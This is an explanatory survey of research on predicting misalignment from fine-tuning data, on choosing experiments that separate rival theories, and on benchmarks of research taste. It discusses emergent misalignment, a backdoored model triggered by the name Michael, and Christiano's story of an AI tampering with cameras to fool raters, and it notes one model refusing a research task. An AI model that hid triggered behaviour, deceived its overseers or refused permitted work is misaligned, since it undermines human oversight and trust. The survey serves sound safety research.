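Frontier language models that read only the question and 100 training examples did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behavior did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.448, though they were also less capable models than the other forecasters. When Chen and colleagues showed three frontier models how weaker models behaved after training on the same data, the AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76.

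### How the best forecaster works

The decomposed forecaster in the last row splits the job into steps.

1. One language model searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns.
2. A second model uses the report to score how coherently the data push toward each failure mode. Call the score for the failure mode in question γ, and the highest score across all failure modes B.
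3. A logistic regression combines γ and B with α, the past frequency of the failure mode, and b, how often the target model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

The probability is 12% for an average case and 48% if γ and B are both one standard deviation above average. γ and B are so closely correlated that their separate weights mean little, so the negative weight on γ is weak evidence that data aimed at a particular failure made that failure less likely. Dropping either variable slightly improves the AUROC.

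GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when it received the same four signals in its prompt. But its probabilities were so far off that it had a worse Brier score than the constant forecast.

Much of the score comes from knowing which failures are common. A forecast based only on the past frequency of each failure mode has an AUROC of 0.713, higher than that of any frontier model that Chen and colleagues prompted directly. But this forecast is the same for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to tell which of two datasets is more likely to cause sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, its AUROC was exactly 0.5. The full forecaster reached 0.792 on this harder comparison, and a version that did not read the data reached 0.700.

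The forecaster is worse at predicting differences between models. Three of its four signals are the same for every target model, and the fourth adds little. In the training cases, about 40% of the variation in outcomes was specific to the combination of model and dataset, although this share includes noise. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. A theory of how a particular model learns from particular data would have to predict that 40% better.

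The 426 test questions are also not independent of one another. They come from only 27 fine-tuned models, and six of the nine datasets are versions of one collection of chatbot conversations, UltraChat. The reported standard error of under 0.03 is calculated as if the questions were independent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with other random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

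### What counts as misaligned

Choosing between four written answers is only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation. Also, in 15% of the "yes" cases outside the harmless datasets, the frequency of the misaligned option rose by less than one percentage point.

When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, the two measures gave different results. Removing suspicious examples from UltraChat lowered misalignment on the multiple-choice questions for all four models they tried. But in simulated conversations of up to 30 turns with one of these models, GPT-4.1, filtering made no clear difference.

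A standard test can also miss the behavior. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The second stage greatly reduced misalignment on the usual questions, but the model still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure-code data. If only the usual questions were scored, a forecaster who had predicted no misalignment would be marked correct even though the model was still misaligned. Some of the test prompts should therefore resemble the training data, and forecasters should know this beforehand.

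### Predicting one domain from another

In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, proposed a quantitative law for how far a behavior spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave such advice there and in other domains. If these rates are p_in and p_out, the law is

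Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. With the illustrative values a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time is predicted to give unsafe advice in the other domain 31% of the time. The prediction rises to 54% if the medical rate is 84%, and to 77% if it is 98%.

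With all five models pooled, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (an R² of 0.9 or more) in each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison. This is partly because the training runs used step sizes from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Some models hardly changed while others learned the behavior thoroughly, and such a wide range makes a high R² more likely. It is more surprising that different models fell near the same line.

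Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, though the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. Sycophancy may be easier to predict because its line is close to p_out = p_in, the line for a behavior that spreads completely.

In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted less accurately than the held-out model's own average would have. OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. After training on extreme-sports advice, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, against 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted its unsafe cooking advice from its sports advice, R² was −6.81 and the error was about 14 points. OLMo's cooking rates varied little, which lowers R² for any given error, but the law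 provides no way to identify the exceptions in advance.

The slope also depends on which layers are trained. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 when only the last three were. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of models with nearly equal in-domain rates. When both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, the one with trained last layers usually gave much less of it in other domains, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered. Weight decay and low-rank training, which restricts how the weights can change, had little effect on the slope for unsafe advice.

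The choice of judge changes the rates far more than the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues' judge rated up to 98% of a model's medical answers unsafe, but the highest rate under Betley and colleagues' scoring rules was about 25%. Each set of scores gave an approximately straight line, and the slopes were similar, so a forecast of the slope may hold for a new judge even if a forecast of the rate does not.

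The law cannot be used to screen a dataset before training, because p_in can only be measured after fine-tuning. Its prediction for the other domains still counts as a forecast if the line was fixed beforehand, and the forecast is useful if behavior in those domains is harder to test.

The idea comes from a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues, who found similar linear relations between classifiers' accuracy on familiar data and on data from a new source. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, held across many architectures and training settings. Mukherjee and colleagues list known exceptions in which pretraining moves a model to a different line, or noisy data or the benchmark's design changes the relation. For example, if a cue in the training images indicates the opposite label in the new images, the classifiers that rely on it most will do better on the familiar data and worse on the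 new images.

A cue could also make the line's predictions wrong for personas. Clarke and colleagues' student model, for example, answered in German only when a prompt mentioned Michael. A line fitted to models trained without such a cue would probably have predicted much more German in answers to ordinary prompts.

### Forecasts from the untrained model

Other researchers try to predict the effect of fine-tuning from a model's activations before any training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time with two methods, and measured how each training run affected all 66.

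A language model scored from 0 to 1 how well each model followed a value when that value conflicted with another. If training raised the score from s to s′, Liu and colleagues recorded the effect as (s′ − s)/(1 − s), the share of the possible improvement. If the score fell, they used (s′ − s)/s. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is recorded as 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 as −0.5.

The forecasts came from comparing the model's activations for responses that support a value with its activations for responses that oppose it. The difference gives each value a direction, and the forecast is that training on one value will help values with similar directions. The rank correlation between this similarity and the measured effects was 0.45, which leaves most of the differences in effects unexplained, since its square is about 0.2. For similarity between the values' written descriptions, the correlation was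 only 0.05, so the descriptions are almost no guide to the effects of training.

Part of the problem could be that similarity is symmetric, while training on honesty might affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty. But Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect symmetric measure could reach 0.89, so asymmetry explains only a small part of the shortfall.

It seems to matter more for steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models along directions for various behaviors and measured the effects on 67 behaviors. Among pairs in which each behavior clearly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between directions explained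 at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues did better by using unsteered text to estimate how a change in one layer would carry through to a later one, then using a probe to read off its effect. They correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases they had flagged as major side effects. These results may not carry over to fine-tuning, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers and, unlike fine-tuning, showed no steady change in slope from early layers to late ones.

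In February 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a more direct method on datasets that look harmless but carry a hidden preference, as in subliminal learning. Without fine-tuning the model, they averaged its activations over the dataset, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers as the forecast. The table gives the share of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the preferred animal, place or leader.

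| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right but badly underestimates the effect, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the hidden preference did not cause most of that fall. The forecast did not account for the effects fine-tuning has regardless of the data's content, which Chen and colleagues' comparison with harmless datasets was meant to remove.

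Wang, Xu and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, so these numbers are not strictly forecasts either. In one of their tests on the Reagan data, the forecast was 15.4% with a multiple of 1, 21.0% with 2 and 2.4% with 3. They could make the test stricter by choosing the multiple on some datasets and keeping it fixed for new ones.

### Choosing questions that are hard to guess

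Researchers have also trained models to predict how they would generalize. They put examples from a dataset into a model's prompt and trained it to answer as a copy of itself would after fine-tuning on that dataset. A model with 4 billion weights learned to do this for new areas of bad advice and beat simpler methods, but one with half a billion weights did not.

But these cases are easy to guess. Anyone who has seen bad career advice lead to bad financial advice can predict a similar result for education or health. The researchers therefore looked for generalization that people would not expect, including nine cases reported in larger models. They could not reproduce any truly surprising cases in models with up to 14 billion weights, so they don't know whether their method can predict such cases.

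A benchmark made up mostly of easy cases can hide this weakness. Suppose a forecaster can use surface clues to correctly rank 80% of the pairs in an AUROC calculation but has to guess on the rest. Its expected AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, although it does no better than chance on the pairs that require a theory.

Chen and colleagues made some of their questions harder by keeping only bad examples that a GPT-5 safety monitor had failed to flag. A forecaster therefore can't succeed on these questions just by spotting openly harmful text. But none of their datasets looks harmful while being safe to train on, so the questions do little to penalize a forecaster that treats every sign of bad behavior as dangerous.

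One remedy, suggested by the datasets from earlier experiments, is to ask about matched pairs. The insecure-code dataset and its educational version contain the same code, but in GPT-4o only the first caused broad misalignment. A forecaster who looks only at the code, or only at how common the failure is, has to give both the same probability and does no better than chance on the pair. The questions should also include pairs in which the more innocent-looking dataset does more harm. Clarke and colleagues' clean number lists qualify, because adding them strengthened the hidden behavior. Wang, Xu and colleagues may have found another candidate. In their experiment, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses 47.9% of the time after training on secure code and 45.4% of the time after training on insecure code. The difference is small, so someone should repeat the experiment before using it as a question.

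A language model can also answer famous examples from memory. For instance, one trained on text about emergent misalignment can answer "yes" for insecure code. The pairs therefore need new data, and the forecasts need to be recorded before anyone fine-tunes the models.

Selecting the questions that existing forecasters get wrong yields hard questions, but also questions whose recorded answers are mistaken. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their outcomes, or roughly nine of the 426, would change if they sampled the models' answers again. If most of these were among the 43 questions with the worst forecasts, about a fifth of the hard set could be noise. Repeating the measurement on every selected question and keeping only those whose answer stays the same would remove most of this noise.

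## Choosing the test on which rival theories disagree most

Many fine-tuning experiments would be little help in determining which theory is right, because the theories predict similar results. Almost every account of emergent misalignment predicts that a model trained on bad medical advice will give bad financial advice too. Experiments take time and computing power, so it is worth calculating beforehand how well a test would distinguish between the theories.

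### Expected information gain

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley valued an experiment by how much it should teach the experimenter. The measure comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. If there are two rival theories and one of them has probability p, the experimenter's uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

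This is 1 bit at even odds, 0.81 bits when p is 75%, and zero when the experimenter is certain. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the calculation averages over the possible results:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

For a test with a yes-or-no outcome and two theories at even odds, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "yes" under each theory. The gain is then

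H((p₁ + p₂)/2) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂)]/2

The first term is how unsure the experimenter is about the result, and the second is how unsure they would still be if they knew the right theory. The result of a coin toss is very uncertain, but knowing the right theory wouldn't help anyone predict it, so the gain is zero.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that an experimenter can define the gain for almost any quantity, as long as they can simulate outcomes under each hypothesis. The experimenter can also recalculate the gain after every result to choose the next test.

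### A choice between two fine-tuning tests

The probabilities in this example are invented. A persona theory and a similarity theory start at even odds, and an experimenter can test them by fine-tuning a model either on harmful advice or on the same content rewritten as code. In both tests, the experimenter then asks the model ordinary advice questions and records whether misalignment appears.

| Training data | Probability of misalignment, persona theory | Probability of misalignment, similarity theory | Expected gain |
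|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.014 bits |
| Same content as code | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.30 bits |
| Same content as code, but the rewriting may have changed the meaning | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 bits |

For the second row, the average prediction is 0.4, so the gain is H(0.4) − [H(0.7) + H(0.1)]/2 = 0.971 − 0.675, or about 0.30 bits. The probability that misalignment does not appear is 0.9 under the similarity theory and 0.3 under the persona theory. If it does not appear, the probability of the similarity theory rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If it does appear, the probability of the persona theory rises from 0.5 to 0.875. In the advice test, misalignment will probably appear, which would raise the probability of the persona theory only to 0.53.

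The gain also depends on how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1. If the two theories gave probabilities of 1 and 0.9 in the advice test, they would still be ten points apart, but the gain would be 0.05 bits instead of 0.014, because a single failure would refute the first theory.

The third row assumes an even chance that the rewriting removed whatever made the advice harmful, in which case both theories would predict misalignment with probability 0.1. The persona theory's overall prediction then drops to 0.4, halfway between 0.7 and 0.1. A negative result now raises the probability of the similarity theory only to 0.60, because a bad rewrite could also explain the result, which is an example of Duhem's problem. If people can reliably compare the two versions before any training, the information gain returns to 0.30 bits for a rewrite that passes this check.

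The amount of work each test takes can change the choice. Suppose the code test takes ten times as much work as one advice test because the data must be rewritten and checked. Ten advice tests with independent results would provide about 0.13 bits, so the code test is still the better choice if it provides 0.30 bits, but not if it provides 0.09. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because ten runs on the same dataset with different random seeds might nearly all come out the same way. The ten tests would need different datasets or models.

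A yes-or-no outcome also loses information. When Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind, changing the format cut misalignment by about half, so an experimenter would do better to derive a predicted rate from each theory.

### Letting the rival theory adjust

Many theories have adjustable constants, and a rival that fits badly with one set of constants may fit well with another. In 1975 the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced a criterion, T-optimality, that takes this into account. It treats one model, f₁, as true and lets the other, f₂, choose the constants θ that fit best. The experimenter then picks the measurement points x at which the remaining misfit is largest:

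maximize over the choice of points: min over θ of the average of [f₁(x) − f₂(x, θ)]²

*T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) describes an example that compares a constant with a quadratic curve. Suppose the true curve is x² between −1 and 1. If we measure only at the two ends, both values are 1, and a constant of 1 fits perfectly. If we take half the measurements at 0 and half at the ends, the best constant is 0.5, which misses every measurement by 0.5. No other choice of points gives the best constant a larger misfit.

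Two scaling laws may look different with their published constants but agree almost everywhere after refitting to the same runs. The useful runs for testing them are those on which the refitted laws still disagree.

The drawback of T-optimality is that the best points depend on which curve is assumed to be true. If the assumed curve is (x − 1)² instead of x², the best design takes half the measurements at each end, which is the design that failed before.

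### Images that make models disagree

Scientists who study perception also find it hard to tell rival models apart using ordinary stimuli. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard networks and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks make nearly identical predictions of brain responses to natural sounds. One solution is to have a computer create the stimuli on which two models' predictions differ most.

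Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, illustrate this with the perceived contrast between a square and a darker background. One model computes contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other divides this difference by the background's brightness. Suppose a screen can show brightness from 10 to 100. A square of 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 have the same contrast under the first model, but contrasts of 2 and 0.25 under the second. If people easily see that their contrasts differ, the first model is wrong. The experimenter then swaps the models' roles, using a square of 20 on 10 and a square of 100 on 50, which have the same contrast under the second model but not under the first.

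They applied the method to two formulas for image quality. Mean squared error compares images pixel by pixel, while the structural similarity index compares local patterns. Starting from ten photographs at ten levels of noise, they synthesized 200 pairs of images that one formula scored as equal and the other as very different. Five people, one of them an author, chose the better image in each pair. At medium and high noise, these people agreed on the better image much more often when the pair differed in structural similarity but had equal mean squared error than when the reverse was true. Structural similarity was therefore the better model, although it also missed some visible differences.

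Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, extended the idea to networks that recognize objects. Their basic score for an image x is

min { p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that network A gives to class a, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that network B gives to a different class b. The score is high only if both networks are confident and they contradict each other. Starting from random noise, a computer changes the pixels step by step to raise the score, until, for example, one network detects a 7 and the other a 3. At least one of them must be wrong, and people's judgments show which.

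| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks compared | 9 | 7 |
| Synthesized images | 720 | 420 |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60 |
| Best network overall | One that models what each digit looks like | One trained both to classify images and to model them |
| Best on ordinary images alone | Networks trained only to classify | A classifier first trained on ImageNet |

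People rated how likely each image was to contain each class, and Golan and colleagues correlated these ratings with the networks' probabilities. When both networks in a pair had standard training and had learned only to classify, their controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both networks. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the other people's average ratings did.

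The last two rows of the table show that the winner depends on the images. Synthesized images made up nearly 90% of each set, so the overall score mostly measures performance on disputed cases. That suits a test of which network is more like human vision on unfamiliar images, but it poorly estimates how well either network predicts people's everyday judgments.

A defender can also object that images synthesized from noise are outside a network's scope, an objection Wang and Simoncelli anticipated to their own stimuli. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) avoids synthesis by searching a large collection of unlabeled images for those on which classifiers disagree most. To test theories of fine-tuning, one would similarly search existing datasets for those on which the theories' forecasts differ most before writing strange new ones.

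In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) still synthesized their images, but used a generator that produces object-like pictures. They made 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four ImageNet classifiers disagree, and 60 people chose between the two classifiers' labels. Each person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time on the images aimed at it, but 64.6–72.0% on images aimed at the others.

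Every choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers in dispute, so the four had to average 50% on the images aimed at them. One could still have scored well above the others, but none did. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues showed that a classifier with the right probabilities would have scored about 86% even on images aimed at it. Similarly, if two theories of fine-tuning give opposite yes-or-no forecasts in every selected case, their average accuracy on those cases is 50%, however accurate they are on others. The selected cases can show which theory is better, but measuring accuracy in general also requires a random sample of cases.

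### Missing and vague theories

Golan and colleagues would ideally have chosen images by expected information gain, but they considered this difficult without strong assumptions, one of which is that the true model is among the candidates. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* later applied this Bayesian approach to judgments of faces.

If the assumed model is wrong, calculating expected information gain can steer the experimenter away from the evidence that would reveal the error. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line. Measurements at the ends of the range are always expected to give the most information about the line's coefficients, so the experimenter never measures in the middle. With measurements only at −1 and 1, the curve x² would look like a flat line.

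The invented fine-tuning example has the same problem. Suppose the experimenter repeats the code test on ten independent datasets, and misalignment appears in four. The persona theory predicted about seven and the similarity theory about one. Starting from even odds, the calculation gives the persona theory a probability of 77%. But four or fewer would occur only about 5% of the time if the persona theory were true, and four or more about 1% of the time if the similarity theory were true. A sensible experimenter would look for a third theory, which the formula can't provide.

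One remedy, from Catanach and Das's *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023), is to add a criterion for how well an experiment can detect that the assumed model is wrong. Another, from *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), is to change how the experimenter updates on data. The paper reports that this tends to beat the standard method when the model is wrong and can match it when the model is right. A cruder precaution is to choose some of the tests at random.

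Many accounts of emergent misalignment are too vague to supply the probabilities the formula needs. If the persona theory is compatible with any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in the code test, the expected gain could be anything from zero to 0.53 bits. A critic can fill in a number, but then the test is partly of the critic's guess, and defenders can disown that guess after a failure. It is better to ask the theory's proponents for the number. They could protect their theory from losing to the rival by giving the same number as the rival, but then no result could favor their theory either.

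### False alarms from searching for failures

Choosing a test in advance is different from running many tests and reporting the failures. Suppose a critic tries a theory on 100 datasets, and the theory is wrong about two of them. Each test detects a real failure 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. On average, the critic finds 1.6 real failures and 4.9 false ones, so about three-quarters of the reported failures are due to chance. By Mayo's standard of severity, finding at least one failure is almost no evidence against the theory, because the critic would very probably have found one even if the theory were right about every dataset.

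Repeating the test on the cases that failed removes most of the false alarms. In this example, about 1.3 real failures and 0.2 false ones would remain after a second round. The repeat has to use new training runs and new test questions, because rescoring the same answers would reproduce the same chance result. Golan and colleagues repeated their experiment on the small photographs with new synthesized images and 30 new people, and the results were virtually identical.

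Reznik and colleagues instead used a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences to 5%. This protects against chance variation in people's answers, but not against peculiarities of one trained network. They had only one trained copy of each classifier, so, as they acknowledge, they can't tell whether a failure is common to that type of network or specific to that copy. A critic who finds a failure in one fine-tuned model has the same problem. The critic should repeat the fine-tuning from other random seeds and, if the theory is meant to cover them, on other models. Only the new runs should be used to estimate how badly the theory failed, because a search tends to pick failures that look larger than they are.

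## How well people and AI models choose experiments

Lindley's formula can be used to rank a list of tests, but not to come up with them. For example, someone had to think of pairing insecure code with an innocent request. Doing this well takes what researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the effort before the results are known. *TastyBench*, a post on measuring taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Adversarial testing mostly takes tactical taste, because the theory is already given and the tester has to find the case it is most likely to get wrong.

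### Looking for a story in which the plan fails

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a research method that consists largely of imagining failures. The researcher alternates between proposing a way to train AI and looking for a plausible story in which that training produces what Christiano calls an egregiously misaligned system, one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the proposal.

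For example, suppose an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video should get the best rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show a fake scene. A fake scene can look better than any real outcome, so the AI picks one of those plans.

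Christiano then adds detail to the story to see whether it contradicts itself or known facts. In one of his own stories, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads its training data off the simulated copy of its own computer. The story failed this check because a computer can't run a fully detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. He thinks a less extreme version still works.

The method's main advantage is speed, since thinking of a story takes much less time than training a model. It also doesn't depend on what future networks will learn, which nobody knows yet. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a training method that works in every story anyone can think of.

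One objection is that the imagined worst cases may never occur. Real networks are unlikely to learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms, so Christiano could be rejecting good proposals. Christiano replies that powerful networks will probably do some things that resemble the simple cases, and that a training method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. This is a fair reply for a method that is supposed to be safe whatever networks learn, but it would not justify using the same cases to reject a theory of what networks usually do.

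Christiano also concedes that "plausible" is vague. A computer scientist can write down the exact graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and anyone can check it, but nobody can specify a story about the world completely.

An unrealistic scenario is less of a problem when testing theories of fine-tuning, because someone can usually run the experiment. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model that answered in German only when a prompt mentioned Michael. Before they trained it, such a model would have sounded like a contrived worst case.

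### Asking a language model for a surprising experiment

Researchers have proposed using AI to help choose experiments. A person would enter an assumption behind an alignment plan, and a language model would suggest an experiment that could challenge it. If someone has already done the experiment, the model would also give the result.

One example is the assumption that nobody can train a useful neural network without nonlinear functions such as the rectifier. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers is just one linear function. But computers round numbers, which can make the layers nonlinear. If a computer replaces everything smaller than some limit m with zero, then 0.6m becomes 0 while 1.2m stays the same, so doubling the input doesn't double the output. Jakob Foerster tested whether a network could learn using only this kind of nonlinearity, and found that the imperfections of computer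 arithmetic were enough to train a competent one. The result is surprising because few people would think to list exact arithmetic as an auxiliary assumption.

Another sample concerns the assumption that a model trained on partly noisy data learns that some of the data is noise, instead of learning an intricate rule that fits all of it. The suggested test is to fine-tune the model on clean data. If it adapts very slowly, it may have learned the intricate rule. Nobody had run this test when the proposal was written, so it is a better example of what a critic needs than Foerster's result, which a model could have recalled from its training text.

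Memorization is a problem for any test based on published work. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* tests whether models can propose the supporting experiments of safety papers. It listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorized a paper from that December. A commenter found this implausible and doubted that any of the models had memorized the papers, but worried about the small number of papers in the test.

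A critic also needs a wide range of ideas. Chen (2026) found in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that strong language models produce reasonable ideas, but that the range of those ideas is narrower than that of human researchers and systematically shifted from it. If several copies of one model search for a theory's weak points, they may all look in the same places.

### Measuring taste by results

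*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste without relying on published papers. It uses eight new, open-ended research tasks that are kept secret, including choosing pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, so the tested model's programming skill should matter less. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

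They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding model and the same budget. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The measure of taste is how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score:

1. Compare the final scores of the expert's run and the model's run, and take the lower one.
2. Find when the stronger run first reached that score.
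3. Count the weaker run as having used its whole budget.
4. Divide the expert's hours by the model's hours.

If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If it finishes with the score the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to get a result that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 hours down to 9. The interval is wide because the multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another would average to 2, even though the model was slower than the expert on the second task. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone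 on the other seven gives almost the same figure, 2.25.)

The figure is also partly indirect. A direct comparison does not measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare recent models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and multiply the result by Opus 5.0's multiplier against the experts. This assumes that the ratios can be multiplied, although they come from different points on the scoring scale.

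A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the final results were 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025, the multipliers of the best models have doubled about every three months, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold if progress slows late in a run. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours, reaching 95% of the final score in the first 10 and spending the other 30 on the last 5%. A model that ends at 95% has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a gain of 5 percentage points quadruples the multiplier.

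In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model that tested theories this way would often mistake random variation for a failure of the theory.

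None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this isn't evidence that the models were less original than the experts.

They also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score before anyone ran it. Experimenters need this skill to avoid wasting time on tests with obvious results. The simplest baseline predicts the same score as in the previous experiment. The models have closed about half the gap between this baseline's error and the minimum error that random variation allows. In a separate trial, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 spend more time thinking between experiments. It then often recorded numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent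 with no improvement.

All of these tasks have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier, measured against experts who had been able to see their scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter. TasteVal also doesn't measure whether a model that is good at choosing experiments to raise a score is good at finding cases where a theory's prediction fails, as an adversarial tester must.

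### Measuring taste by expert opinion

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured whether models can tell which AI safety proposals are worth pursuing. A language model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A model is right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

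Claude Fable 5 did best of the models, matching the labels 60% of the time. To estimate how often people would agree with the labels, Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score at random from those given by researchers who had not discussed it with the labeler. This gave 77% agreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

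Fable 5's score of 60% on the 92 pairs could be luck, because if all 19 models in the main comparison had guessed at random, the best would be expected to score about 60%. But it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that combined proposals written for different questions, which would be unlikely by guessing. Together, these scores imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from this bias and not from a general lack of judgment.

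General ability predicted the score poorly. Claude Opus 5.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance here.

In a discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a commenter objected to the comparison between researchers and models because the researchers had been able to talk to each other and change their minds, while the models had not. The person who replied agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

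| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Design a series of experiments | Choose between two written proposals |
| Feedback | A score after each experiment | None |
| Standard of success | Score on held-out data | One researcher's confident preference |
| Human comparison | Best expert attempt on each task | 77% agreement with the labels |
| Best model in the original study | 2.3 times as efficient | 60% agreement |

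Opus 5.0 was about level with the experts on the four TasteVal tasks used for the hidden-score test, but near chance on TASTE. The most important difference is probably that TasteVal checks answers against results, while TASTE checks them against researchers' judgments. A model can try an unpopular idea in TasteVal and get credit if it works. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so a model that correctly disagreed with the researchers would lose points. Experts can agree and still be wrong, like those who failed to predict emergent misalignment.

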